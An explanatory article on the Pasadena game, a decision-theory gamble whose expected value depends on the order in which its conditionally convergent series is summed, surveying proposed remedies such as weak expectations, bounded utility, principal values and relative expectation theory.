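# The Pasadena game: a gamble whose expected value depends on the order of summation

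## What is the Pasadena game, and why does its expected value depend on ordering?

The Pasadena game is a hypothetical gamble in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. It consists of a series of coin tosses with known odds, and each possible ending brings a fixed, finite reward or penalty. The philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek devised it in *Vexing expectations* (2004) as a relative of the older St Petersburg game, whose expected value is infinite. The Pasadena game has no expected value, because its rewards and penalties, each multiplied by its probability, add up to different totals in different orders, and nothing in the game seems to determine which order to use.

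The expected value (or expectation) of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a bet on a fair coin gains an agent 10 units of utility on heads and loses 4 on tails. Utility is a numerical measure of how good an outcome is for the agent. It need not be proportional to money, since a second million dollars may do a person less good than the first. The bet's expected value is ½ × 10 + ½ × (−4) = 5 − 2 = 3. According to standard decision theory, the agent should be willing to give up anything worth less than 3 units to take the bet, and should prefer it to every bet with a lower expectation. The order of addition doesn't matter here, because 5 − 2 and −2 + 5 are the same number, and the same is true for any gamble with finitely many outcomes.

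In the Pasadena game, someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads, on toss n. The player receives 2^n/n units of utility if n is odd and loses that amount if n is even, so the payoff is (−1)^(n−1) × 2^n/n.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | +8/3 | +1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |
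| 5 | 1/32 | +32/5 | +1/5 |
| 6 | 1/64 | −32/3 | −1/6 |

Three plays in four end by the second toss, with a gain or loss of 2. The rarer outcomes have larger payoffs, without limit in either direction. In the last column, the 2^n in the payoff cancels the 2^n in the probability, leaving the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …. Added from the top down, its running totals are 1, 0.5, 0.833, 0.583, 0.783, 0.617 and so on. They alternate above and below ln 2 (the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693), getting closer each time. Someone adding in this order would therefore conclude that the game is worth about 0.69 units.

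### Adding the same terms in another order

Nobody can finish adding infinitely many terms. The total of an infinite series is the number that its running totals approach, and those running totals depend on which terms come first. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* takes the Pasadena terms one positive and two negative at a time:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

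Every term of the original series appears here exactly once. Combining the positive term in each group of three with the first negative term after it gives 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/10 − 1/12 + …, which is the original series with every term halved. Its sum is ½ ln 2, or about 0.347.

There is a general rule for patterns of this kind. Take p positive terms, then q negative terms, and repeat. The first k positive terms add up to roughly ½ ln k + ln 2 + c, where c is a constant of about 0.289, and the first k negative terms add up to roughly −(½ ln k + c). Both approximations become exact in the limit. After m rounds the running total contains mp positive terms and mq negative ones, so it lies close to ½ ln(mp) + ln 2 − ½ ln(mq). The constant has dropped out, and m cancels as well, leaving

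total = ln 2 + ½ ln(p/q).

| Positive terms, then negative terms | Total |
|---|---|
| 1, then 1 | 0.693 |
| 2, then 1 | 1.04 |
| 1, then 2 | 0.347 |
| 1, then 4 | 0 |
| 1, then 16 | −0.693 |

Summing the terms of the expected value with four penalties after each reward gives zero, so the game looks neutral. With sixteen penalties after each reward, the total is the negative of the one found by summing in the order of the tosses, so the game looks unfavorable.

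A series is absolutely convergent if its total stays finite when all its terms are made positive, and such a series has the same total in every order. The Pasadena series is not absolutely convergent. Without the minus signs it is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit because 1/3 and 1/4 together exceed 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. A series that converges in one order but is not absolutely convergent is called conditionally convergent. The nineteenth-century mathematician Bernhard Riemann proved that rearranging the terms of any such series can make it converge to any number, or diverge to plus or minus infinity.

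His proof gives a recipe. To reach a target of 1.5, we add positive terms until the total passes it, at 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 = 1.533. We then add negative terms until the total falls below the target, which takes only −1/2 and leaves 1.033. The next positive terms, 1/7, 1/9, 1/11, 1/13 and 1/15, bring the total to 1.522, then −1/4 takes it down to 1.272, and the process repeats. The positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms alone to minus infinity, so there are always enough left to cross the target again. Every term is eventually used. At each crossing, the total misses the target by no more than the size of the last term added, and the terms shrink towards zero, so the running totals converge to 1.5. To reach infinity instead, we raise the target after each crossing.

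The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists 345.68 as one possible answer for the game's value. The recipe can reach it, but must add about 10^299 rewards before the first penalty.

Mathematicians define expectations in a way that avoids this problem. In *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, Sprenger and Heesen follow the usual practice of assigning a gamble an expectation only if the sum of its probability-weighted payoffs converges absolutely, with a possible exception for gambles in which only the gains, or only the losses, add up to infinity. In the Pasadena game, both the gains and the losses add up to infinity, so the game has no expectation under this definition.

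### The dropped cards

Nover and Hájek accept this standard mathematics, and their argument concerns what an agent should make of it. They imagine the payoffs written on a stack of cards, one for each possible outcome. The top card pays $2 if the first heads is on toss 1, with a dollar standing for one unit of utility. They accidentally drop the cards and pick them up in a different order. The player is not troubled, because the game consists only of the conditional payoffs on the cards, which haven't changed, so it is worth the same as before. Yet a player who adds up the cards from the top gets 0.693 from one stack and 0 from another, and a suitable reordering can produce any other total.

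By the mathematical definition, the game has no expectation, but an agent who is offered it still has to accept or decline. Hájek and Nover complain that decision theory "goes silent when we want it to speak". The theory also fails to settle cases that look easy. If the player is charged a million units to play, the gamble still has no expectation, so the theory gives no more reason to refuse it than if the price were one unit. It also doesn't rank the game below the Altadena game, which pays one unit more whatever happens. In a sequel, *Perplexing expectations* (2006), Hájek and Nover traced the gap to the theory's axioms about preference, which leave the game's value indeterminate, and suggested that further axioms might settle it.

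It is hard to see why the order of the tosses should matter to a player who cares only about payoffs and their probabilities. Nover and Hájek set out to rebut three replies, the first of which was that the order of the tosses is the proper order for the cards. The game can also be run without any tosses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes generating the same probabilities with a single dart thrown at a line, where the first half of the line stands for heads on toss 1, the next quarter for heads on toss 2, and so on. The encyclopedia uses the dart to answer the worry that infinitely many tosses would take too long, but the dart also makes all the outcomes available at the same instant, and the segments could be laid out along the line in any sequence.

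Nover and Hájek hold that the Pasadena game is more paradoxical than the St Petersburg game, in which the player wins 2^n units if the first heads comes on toss n. In the St Petersburg game, each payoff multiplied by its probability is 1, so the expectation is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite in every order because there are no negative terms. One might think this is the worse problem for decision theory, because it implies that an agent should pay any finite price for a ticket that wins 4 units or less three times in four. The theory has no such absurd implication for the Pasadena game, since it makes no recommendation there.

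In a 2022 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Hájek answered with an argument for the infinite value. A St Petersburg game that ends with no prize if heads has not come up by the tenth toss has an expected value of 10. If the limit is eleven tosses, the expected value is 11, with twelve it is 12, and so on without limit. The full game always pays at least as much as any of these shortened games, and sometimes more, so it is better than all of them and therefore worth more than any finite amount.

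No similar argument works for the Pasadena game. The game is worth 1/2 if it is called off after two tosses and 5/6 if it is called off after three. But the full game is neither always better nor always worse than these shortened versions, since playing on may bring a gain of 32/5 or a loss of 4, so their values don't set a lower or upper bound on its value. The shortened games' values do approach ln 2, but only because the game is cut off in toss order. If we instead keep the first hundred cards of a reshuffled stack, then the first thousand, the values approach some other number. By contrast, an agent who accepts infinity as the value of the St Petersburg game knows that it is better than any sure finite prize.

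### What the puzzle assumes

The game needs infinitely many possible outcomes, and no casino could cover its stakes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey remarked that anyone who offers the St Petersburg game is a liar. Hájek grants this in the 80,000 Hours interview but denies that it helps much. Suppose a diner choosing between Chinese food and pizza gives some tiny probability, ε, to playing the Pasadena game at the end of the evening. The expected value of the evening then includes ε × (1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − …). However small ε is, the gains and the losses in this series each still add up to infinity, so the evening has no expected value either. Only a probability of exactly zero avoids the problem, and it seems dogmatic to give probability zero to something merely far-fetched. Hájek accepts that people may have to be dogmatic in practice, but he thinks it is a fault in the theory that they must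 be.

A more substantial assumption is that the payoffs are measured in utility. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli answered the St Petersburg paradox by proposing that the utility of money grows with its logarithm, which makes the expected utility of a game with dollar prizes of 2^n finite. But if the prizes are raised to 2^(2^n) dollars, their logarithms double at every step and the expected utility is infinite again. Bernoulli's remedy does not apply to the Pasadena game, because Nover and Hájek state its payoffs in utility, which already accounts for any diminishing value of money. The prizes also need not be money, and writers on the St Petersburg game have suggested religious or aesthetic experiences.

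Bounding utility does give every gamble an expected value. If no outcome can be better than +B or worse than −B, the absolute values of the probability-weighted payoffs add up to at most B, because the probabilities add up to 1. The series is then absolutely convergent. Suppose an agent's utility follows the Pasadena payoffs up to 100 units in either direction and is flat beyond that. The game is then worth about 0.68 to that agent. An agent whose gains level off at 1,000 and whose losses level off at 10 should value it at about 1.04. The order of the cards no longer matters, but the game's value now depends on the limits, which may differ from person to person. Sprenger and Heesen, who favour bounded utility, acknowledge this subjectivity as a drawback. They also concede that bounding utility can seem to trivialise the paradox, since it turns the Pasadena game into an ordinary gamble.

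Sprenger and Heesen argue that a bound on utility is psychologically realistic. They point out that a rational agent with unbounded utility would stake a long and happy life on a one in 10^100 chance of something even better. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, base their own argument on consistency. They are unimpressed by appeals to psychology or intuition, because people judge large numbers so badly. They also agree with Nover and Hájek that it is far from clear whether real people have bounded utilities, and that the preferences of merely possible people matter to the theory anyway.

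In one example, Lin values money in strict proportion to its amount and owns a St Petersburg ticket, A. A stranger across town offers to exchange it for ticket B, which has the same odds but depends on a different coin, and to add $100. The ride costs $50, and Lin prefers B plus the remaining $50 to A, so she sets out. When she arrives, she learns from the B coin's result that B is worth $16. Her own ticket is still undecided and worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the B coin had shown, because every possible result is finite. Following her preferences at each step was therefore certain to leave her worse off than staying at home. In a variant, Lin foresees that she will change her mind and pays $50 to avoid hearing how a ticket turned out.

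The principle Lin violates is an infinite version of a standard one. If one option is at least as good as another given each possible answer to some question, it should be at least as good overall. Most decision theorists accept this for questions with finitely many answers, partly because people who violate it fall into traps like Lin's. Russell and Isaacs contend that the same reasons apply to questions with infinitely many answers. Some philosophers reject this reasoning because they think rationality governs each choice separately and need not make a sequence of choices come out well. Russell and Isaacs reply that this objection would undermine the finite principle just as much. Their argument also applies to the Pasadena game, although Lin holds a ticket for a different gamble, because the Pasadena rewards grow without limit and one can always build a St Petersburg gamble from such rewards.

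They defend a condition weaker than a bound on utility. It allows some outcomes to be infinitely better than others, but rules out any endless sequence of prospects each at least twice as good as the one before, measured from some fixed baseline. Ordinary bounded utility satisfies this condition, and the Pasadena payoffs violate it.

Either restriction has counterintuitive consequences even for gambles that involve nothing infinite. Russell and Isaacs take an example from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, in which Methuselah says that for any probability, however small, there is some number of extra years of life such that he would rather have that chance of them than a dollar for certain. His preferences seem coherent. But suppose a dollar is worth 1 unit to him and no amount of extra life is worth more than 1,000. Then a 1 in 2,000 chance of extra life is worth at most half a unit, so he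 must take the dollar however many years are offered. Vann McGee argued similarly that if utility is bounded, there must be some future date such that one should give up a thousand years of utter happiness, starting then, for a Snickers bar today.

These are simple choices with two outcomes, which expected utility theory was supposed to handle well, and a bound adopted to deal with infinite gambles changes the answers to them. Russell and Isaacs find Methuselah's preferences reasonable and the Snickers trade odd. They think their argument against Lin is strong, but admit they are not sure what to think. Anyone who accepts Methuselah's preferences still needs another way to value the Pasadena game.

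## Does some way of summing or averaging give the game a single value?

The simplest way to get a single value is to fix the order of the terms. Baker (2007), in *Putting Expectations in Order*, argues that decision theory gives too many conflicting verdicts on the Pasadena game, rather than none, and that expected values should depend on the order of summation. A player would then need only to know which order is correct. The order of the tosses is the obvious candidate, and it gives ln 2.

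Some games have no value even when their terms are summed in a fixed order. Baker's example is the Alternating St Petersburg game, in which gains and losses alternate but the terms do not shrink. If the gains and losses are 2^n units, the series is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, and its running totals alternate between 1 and 0. If they are n times as large, the series is 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, and its running totals, 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …, swing more and more widely. Baker considers his game genuinely paradoxical, unlike the Pasadena game.

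The order of the tosses also seems to be a feature of the equipment more than of the gamble, since the version with a single dart has no tosses to put in order. A casino could also run the game by tossing a series of biased coins until one lands heads. Heads on the first coin would mean the gain of 2, on the second the loss of 2, on the third the loss of 4, on the fourth the gain of 8/3, and so on, with two losses after each gain. The biases can be chosen so that every outcome keeps its original probability. Summing in the order of these tosses gives ½ ln 2, so if the order of the tosses set the game's value, the casino could halve that value by changing its coins.

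The philosopher Jeremy Gwiazda also rejects the order of the tosses. He proposes adding the terms in order of increasing payoff size, whether the payoff is a gain or a loss. This order depends only on the payoffs, so it is the same for the dart and both sets of coins. In the Pasadena game the sizes are 2, 2, 8/3, 4, 32/5 and so on. They never decrease from one toss to the next, so the rule matches the toss order and gives ln 2. One reason to put small payoffs first comes from the behavior of long-run averages.

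### The average of many plays

Terrence Fine showed that the standard axioms of decision theory are compatible with any value for the Pasadena game. Easwaran (2008), in *Strong and weak expectations*, suggested that the results of repeated play might narrow the range of possible values. For an ordinary gamble, the average payoff of many independent plays approaches the expected value, by the law of large numbers. Mathematicians distinguish a strong and a weak sense of "approaches".

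In the strong sense (almost-sure convergence), the average of a player who goes on forever will, with probability 1, eventually enter any given margin around the expected value and stay there. In the weak sense (convergence in probability), the chance that the average of n plays lies within the margin approaches 1 as n grows. Weak convergence allows every player's average to leave the margin again and again, provided that at any late stage few players are outside it. A gamble's strong expectation is the number its averages approach in the strong sense, and its weak expectation is the number they approach in the weak sense. When a strong expectation is finite, it equals the ordinary expected value.

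The Pasadena game has only a weak expectation. A payoff on play n that is larger than n in size moves the average by about 1 or more. The expected size of a payoff is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. The chances of such a large payoff, added over all n, total at least that expected size minus 1, so they also add up to infinity. When the probabilities of independent events add up to infinity, infinitely many of the events occur, with probability 1. The same holds for payoffs larger than 10n or 1,000n, so the average keeps making large jumps. Easwaran proved that, with probability 1, the average eventually takes both arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low values.

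Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014), in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, give a test for the existence of a finite weak expectation. It has two conditions:

- The chance that one payoff is larger than n in size, multiplied by n, must approach zero as n grows. The chance that any of n plays brings such a payoff then approaches zero as well.
- The mean of the payoffs no larger than n, with all larger ones counted as zero, must settle on a number. That number is the weak expectation.

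Let n = 2^k/k, the size of the payoff when the first heads comes on toss k. A larger payoff requires k tails in a row, which has probability 1/2^k, and n times this probability is 1/k, which approaches zero. Between one such n and the next, the product stays below 2/(k+1), so it also approaches zero there. If the larger payoffs are counted as zero, only tosses 1 to k contribute to the mean, and their contribution is 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − … up to the kth term. This sum approaches ln 2, so the Pasadena game has a weak expectation of ln 2. Vallentyne and Lauwers observe that the test amounts to adding the terms in order of increasing payoff size, since a rising cut-off includes the smaller payoffs first.

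The convergence is extremely slow:

| Number of plays, n | Chance that some payoff is larger than n | Mean of payoffs up to n | Standard deviation of the average, leaving out payoffs above n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.5% | 0.730 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.8% | 0.673 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2.9% | 0.707 | 0.24 |

Going from a thousand plays to a million divides the standard deviation of the average by about 32 in an ordinary gamble, but here it falls by less than a third. The chance in the second column first drops below 1% at about 10^28 plays.

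The Alternating St Petersburg game, with payoffs of size 2^k, fails the first condition. When n is a power of 2, the chance of a payoff larger than n in absolute value is 1/n, so n times that chance is always 1. The chance that at least one of n plays has such a payoff therefore stays near 63%, however large n is.

### From many plays to one

Weak expectations have several advantages as values. They agree with the ordinary expected value wherever it exists. The Altadena game has a weak expectation of 1 + ln 2, one unit more than the Pasadena game, as it should. A diner with a probability ε of playing the Pasadena game after dinner can add ε ln 2 to the value of the evening.

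Easwaran argues, tentatively, that weak expectations should also guide a single play. Someone who plays repeatedly at a price slightly above the weak expectation will very probably end up behind, so she should not pay that price for one play either. However, it can take a huge number of plays before a loss becomes very probable. If the price is 0.1 above ln 2, then after a billion plays there is still a 37% chance that at least one payoff was large enough to move the average by 0.1 or more by itself.

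In *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, Alexander (2011) uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that the weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what one play is worth. One such game subtracts 10 units from every payoff in the first 99 tosses and adds about 10 × 2^100 units to the payoff for toss 100. The two changes cancel in expectation, so the weak expectation is still ln 2, but a player whose games all end within 99 tosses will lose more than 9 units per play on average. Easwaran could reply that this objection also counts against ordinary expected values. A ticket that costs 1 unit and has one chance in 10^100 of winning 10^102 has an expected value of 99, but it will almost certainly never win.

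Weak expectations also have difficulties of their own. Vallentyne and Lauwers consider a Pasadena game in which every reward is 1% larger and the penalties are unchanged. Its weak expectation is infinite, because 1% of the rewards' infinite total is still infinite. If the penalties were 1% larger instead, it would be minus infinity. Yet the larger rewards raise the mean by a single unit only if the cut-off is above 10^86 tosses. Vallentyne and Lauwers accept the infinite value, but it is an odd guide for a player who could not tell the game with larger rewards from the original in any run of feasible length.

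Vallentyne finds weak expectations compelling in general, while Lauwers accepts them for one-stage lotteries but not for compound ones, which have several stages. Splitting the Pasadena game into two draws shows the difficulty. The first draw picks a group of outcomes: heads on toss 1, 2 or 4, or on toss 3, 6 or 8, or on toss 5, 10 or 12, and so on. The second picks an outcome within the group. Every group has three outcomes, so it has an ordinary expected value. For the first group, this is (1 − 1/2 − 1/4) ÷ 13/16, or about 0.31. Weighted by the groups' probabilities, the expected values are 1/4, 1/24, 1/60 and so on. Because these are all positive, they add up to ½ ln 2, or about 0.347, in any order. An agent who is willing to swap each group for its expected value should therefore pay 0.347 for the whole game, although the weak expectation of the same payoffs and probabilities is 0.693.

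Sprenger and Heesen object to how Easwaran's argument treats improbable outcomes. After enough plays, the average is close to ln 2 with probability 1 − ε, but this fixes the price only if the player may neglect the remaining ε. She could equally choose a level that the average has less than an ε chance of falling below, and neglect the outcomes below it. Her losses would then be limited and her gains unlimited, so the gamble would have infinite value. If she instead neglected equally improbable high averages, its value would be minus infinity. Sprenger and Heesen argue that requiring her to neglect both ends evenly assumes what Easwaran has to prove.

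Even if their objection is right, ln 2 is still the only number that the averages are increasingly likely to be near as the game is repeated. But the objection casts doubt on the inference from "she will probably end up behind" to "she should not pay". Probably losing is a reason to refuse a gamble only if the improbable gains are too small to make up for it, and in the Pasadena game the improbable gains and the improbable losses are both infinite in expectation.

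The difficulty disappears if utility is bounded. Sprenger and Heesen prove that if each agent's utility is a bounded, continuous and increasing function of money, every agent's price for the average of n plays approaches ln 2 dollars as n grows. For large n, averages far from ln 2 have a probability below any chosen ε, so they can change an agent's expected utility by at most ε times the range of her utility. But the agents may still disagree about the price of a single play. They may also disagree about the price of the total from n plays, which is what a repeated gambler ordinarily receives, because with bounded utility an agent's price for the total need not be n times her price for the average.

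### Principal values

Gwiazda's rule fails for some ordinary gambles. One that pays 1 + 1/2^n with probability 1/2^n has an expected value of 4/3, but it has no smallest payoff to start from. Easwaran fixed this in *Principal Values and Weak Expectations* (2014) by adapting Augustin-Louis Cauchy's idea of a principal value. One counts all payoffs between −M and M at once, treats the rest as zero, and lets M grow. If the resulting mean converges to a number, that number is the gamble's principal value. The truncation test requires this convergence as its second condition, so every finite weak expectation is also a principal value. Some gambles meet the second condition but not the first, so they have a principal value but no weak expectation.

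The standard example is the Cauchy distribution. A pointer stops at a random angle between −90° and 90°, and the payoff is the tangent of the angle. The probability density of the payoffs is a bell-shaped curve called the witch of Agnesi, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Maria Agnesi. *Decision theory meets the Witch of Agnesi* (Alexander 2012) brought the example into this debate. Gains and losses balance at every cut-off M, so the principal value is zero. But the average of a million plays has the same distribution as a single play, so it has an even chance of lying more than 1 unit from zero. The chance that at least one of n plays brings a gain or loss larger than n tends to about 47% as n grows. *The mean* (2012), a mathematical treatment of generalized averages, gives the Cauchy distribution only a "doubly weak mean".

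A principal value therefore cannot be justified by long-run averages, and for the Cauchy gamble it has to be justified by symmetry, so the choice of a symmetrical cut-off matters. If one counts losses up to M but gains up to 2M, the Cauchy gamble's value changes from 0 to about 0.22. The Pasadena game's value remains ln 2 under the same change, because its payoffs nearly double in size with each toss. Raising the limit on gains to 2M therefore adds at most a term or two to the sum, and these terms shrink to zero as M grows. Changing the value takes a much larger imbalance, such as counting gains up to M², which gives 1.04, the same total as ordering the terms with two rewards after each penalty.

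### Ignoring improbable outcomes

Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, defends the principle that rationality does not require anyone to take account of outcomes of arbitrarily low probability. An agent may choose a threshold and ignore outcomes whose probability falls below it, a method Smith calls Truncation. With a threshold of one in a thousand, the agent keeps the first nine tosses of the Pasadena game and values it at 0.746. With a threshold of one in a million, the agent keeps nineteen and values it at 0.719. The value an agent places on a gamble then depends on the threshold as well as on the values and probabilities of its outcomes. Smith accepts this limited departure from what he calls evaluative compositionality, and considers it less serious than the drawbacks of rival proposals.

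The results are close to ln 2 because the rarer outcomes in this game are also the larger ones. But the results also depend on how one divides the outcomes. Suppose someone runs the game with a dart and cuts the segment for toss 2 into a million slivers with slightly different payoffs. Each sliver has a probability of one in four million, so an agent with a threshold of one in a million may drop them all. Since the loss of 2 contributed −1/2, dropping it raises the game's value to about 1.22. Smith's agent can lower the threshold for finely divided gambles, but then needs a rule for how far to lower it.

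Hájek replied to both Gwiazda and Smith in 2014 and treated their solutions as revisions of decision theory. His dispute with Smith is partly about what the theory is for. Practical norms usually allow some tolerance, as when an engineer makes a part to within a millimeter, and demanding that a real person consider every possibility would be pointless. Hájek questions whether that tolerance belongs in a theory of ideal agents. If the theory describes perfect rationality, it should not leave out tiny probabilities just because they are hard to track.

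### Larger number systems

Another response is to use a larger number system. Toby Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses the hyperreals, which include infinite numbers and infinitesimals, numbers closer to zero than any positive fraction. Each sequence of ordinary numbers represents a hyperreal, and two sequences represent the same one if they agree at a "large" set of positions. An ultrafilter specifies which sets are large. Ord takes the value of an infinite series to be the hyperreal represented by its sequence of running totals.

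The value of the series 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … depends on the choice of ultrafilter. It is ω/2 + 1/2 if the odd positions form a large set and −ω/2 if the even ones do, where ω is the infinite number given by the sequence 1, 2, 3, …. Ord prefers to say that it is indeterminate whether the sum is positive. He also mentions averaging over ultrafilters, which would intuitively give 1/4, but he has not worked out how to do it.

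The Pasadena series has no such indeterminacy, because a convergent series always gets a hyperreal value infinitesimally close to its ordinary total. But that total depends on the order of the terms. The hyperreal value is infinitesimally close to ln 2 in toss order, and to ½ ln 2 when two penalties follow each reward. Ord acknowledges, in discussing streams of utility over time, that rearranging infinitely many terms can change a hyperreal sum.

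He suggests ordering a gamble's payoffs from worst to best instead. One would then integrate the quantile function, which gives for each probability P the payoff lying that fraction of the way up the distribution. In the Pasadena game this function goes to minus infinity at one end and to infinity at the other, so one has to choose how much probability to leave out at each end. Leaving out equal amounts gives ln 2 again as those amounts shrink to zero. If the amount left out at the top is the square of the amount left out at the bottom, the total approaches 1.04.

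In *Great Expectations* (2015), Chen and Rubio suggested that the surreal numbers, a still larger system devised by John Conway, could solve both the Pasadena game and Pascal's wager. Surreal numbers suit the wager because they make a half chance of an infinite reward worth less than a certainty of it. *Surreal Decisions* (2020), a later paper by Chen and Rubio, restricts their theory to finitely many states and leaves the summing of conditionally convergent series to future work on surreal analysis. The Pasadena game has no infinite payoffs, and the real numbers already include every finite total its series can reach, so new numbers help little without a reason to prefer one order of summation.

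## Can the game be compared with other gambles without giving it a value?

An agent choosing between two gambles needs to know only which is better, and sometimes this seems obvious even when neither gamble has an expected value. Nover and Hájek's example is the Altadena game, which pays one unit more than the Pasadena game at every outcome, so its payoffs are 3, −1, 11/3, −3, 37/5 and so on. The expected gains and expected losses are both still infinite, so the Altadena game has no expected value either, and expected value theory cannot rank it above the Pasadena game.

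In *No Expectations* (2006), the philosopher Mark Colyvan argued that the Pasadena paradox exposes a limitation of standard decision theory, and that the dominance principle can largely overcome it. By this principle, one gamble is better than another if it pays more in every state, which in these games means every possible result of the tosses. The Altadena game pays more than the Pasadena game in every state, so we can conclude that it is better without adding up a series.

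Dominance is reliable only if the choice does not affect how likely the states are. Meacham (2019), in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, gives an example with two states. One option pays 2 in the first state and −1 in the second, while the other pays 1 and −2, so the first option pays more in both states. But if choosing the first option makes the second state 90% likely, and choosing the other makes the first state 90% likely, the expected values are −0.7 and 0.7, and the dominant option has the lower expected value. This problem does not arise for the coin games, because the agent's choice of game does not affect how the coin lands.

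The standard axioms of decision theory do not determine how the Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg games rank against one another. Fine showed that any combination of finite values for the three games is consistent with the axioms. An agent could satisfy the axioms and value the games at 10, 3 and 1 respectively, even though the Altadena game always pays more than the Pasadena game and the St Petersburg game never pays less than 2.

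The axioms allow this because they constrain a gamble's value through its parts. The Pasadena game has a 1/2 chance of ending on the first toss with a gain of 2. An agent who values the whole game at v must therefore value the game from the second toss on at 2v − 2. She can split off each further toss in the same way, but an infinite remainder is always left, and nothing fixes its value independently of v. The Altadena game has a different remainder, so its value can vary independently of the Pasadena game's.

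In *Complex Expectations* (2008), Hájek and Nover reply that Fine's result should count as a reductio of the standard theory, because a theory that lets an agent value the Pasadena game above the Altadena game conflicts with both intuition and dominance. They call for new axioms. A defender of the standard theory could say that its axioms were only ever minimal conditions, and that adding dominance would exclude such values. That would concede most of what Hájek and Nover want. It would also leave open how much better the Altadena game is, and dominance doesn't rank two gambles when one pays more in most states but slightly less in another.

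### Relative expectations

Colyvan extended his approach in *Relative Expectation Theory* (2008). Instead of evaluating each gamble separately and comparing the results, one takes the difference between their payoffs in each state, multiplies it by the state's probability, and adds up the products:

RE(A, B) = Σ P(s) × (A(s) − B(s)).

Here P(s) is the probability of state s, and A(s) and B(s) are the payoffs of the two gambles in that state. If the series converges absolutely, its total is the relative expectation of A over B. A is better if the total is positive, and the gambles are equally good if it is zero. When both gambles have finite expected values, the total is A's expected value minus B's.

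| First heads on toss | Probability | Altadena payoff | Pasadena payoff | Probability × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −1 | −2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 11/3 | 8/3 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −3 | −4 | 1/16 |

The last column continues 1/32, 1/64 and so on. Its terms are all positive, so they add up to 1 in any order. An agent with a Pasadena ticket should therefore pay up to one unit to exchange it for an Altadena ticket, even though neither ticket has a value of its own.

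The formula also handles cases that dominance cannot. Vallentyne and Lauwers describe a variant of the St Petersburg game that pays 1.8 instead of 2 if the first toss is heads, and one unit more than the original otherwise. Neither game dominates the other, but the variant's relative expectation is ½ × (−0.2) + ½ × 1 = 0.4. The formula can help Hájek's diner, who might play the Pasadena game after either Chinese food or pizza. If the same game would follow both meals in the same states, its payoffs cancel, leaving only the difference between the meals. The payoffs no longer cancel if one meal makes the game slightly more likely, which matters for choices that affect the risk of human extinction.

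The method fails to compare the Pasadena game with a sure payoff of 0, because the differences are then just the Pasadena payoffs and the formula returns the original series, which is not absolutely convergent. It also fails for any other sure payoff, since the gains and losses still each add up to infinity. Meacham considers this a mild failing, because it is not obvious whether an agent should prefer the Pasadena game to nothing. It seems more serious when the game costs a million units, since the formula still gives no reason to refuse.

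The formula also fails for two Pasadena games played with the same coin, one ending at the first heads and the other at the first tails. Because the coin is fair, each payoff has the same probability in both games, but the games pay it in different states.

| Tosses | Probability | Heads game | Tails game | Probability × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, tails | 1/4 | 2 | −2 | +1 |
| Tails, heads | 1/4 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
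| 2 heads, tails | 1/8 | 2 | 8/3 | −1/12 |
| 2 tails, heads | 1/8 | 8/3 | 2 | +1/12 |
| 3 heads, tails | 1/16 | 2 | −4 | +3/8 |
| 3 tails, heads | 1/16 | −4 | 2 | −3/8 |

Each term can be paired with one of the opposite sign, and adding the terms in these pairs gives zero. But the terms after k tosses are about 1/k in size, so the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms alone to minus infinity. The series is therefore only conditionally convergent, and the formula makes the two games incomparable. For the same reason, the formula does not rank an Altadena game that ends at the first tails above a Pasadena game that ends at the first heads.

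### Matching payoffs by rank

According to Meacham, Colyvan later suggested with Hájek, in *Making Ado Without Expectations* (2016), treating equally probable states as the same state. To compare a bet that pays $5 if a coin lands heads with one that pays $6 if a die shows an even number, one would pair heads with even and tails with odd. The outcomes of the heads game and the tails game could be paired in the same way. Meacham objects that the pairing depends on how one divides up the states. One could instead describe the coin and the die together, with four states such as "heads and even", and then there is nothing to pair. The suggestion also fails if one coin is very slightly biased, because its outcomes no longer have the same probabilities as the other coin's, yet so small a bias should hardly matter.

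His own method ignores states. It ranks each gamble's payoffs from worst to best and compares the payoffs that have the same rank. Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, credits this strengthened theory to both papers and states it with the quantile function v(P), which Ord also uses:

RE(A, B) = ∫₀¹ (v_A(P) − v_B(P)) dP.

In the Pasadena game, the losses have a total probability of 1/3. The loss of 2 therefore covers P = 1/12 to 1/3, the gain of 2 covers 1/3 to 5/6, and the gain of 8/3 covers 5/6 to 23/24. Larger losses lie below P = 1/12 and larger gains above P = 23/24. The Altadena game's quantile function is one unit higher everywhere, whether or not it uses the same coin, so the integral of the difference is 1. The heads game and the tails game have the same quantile function, so they are equally good by this comparison.

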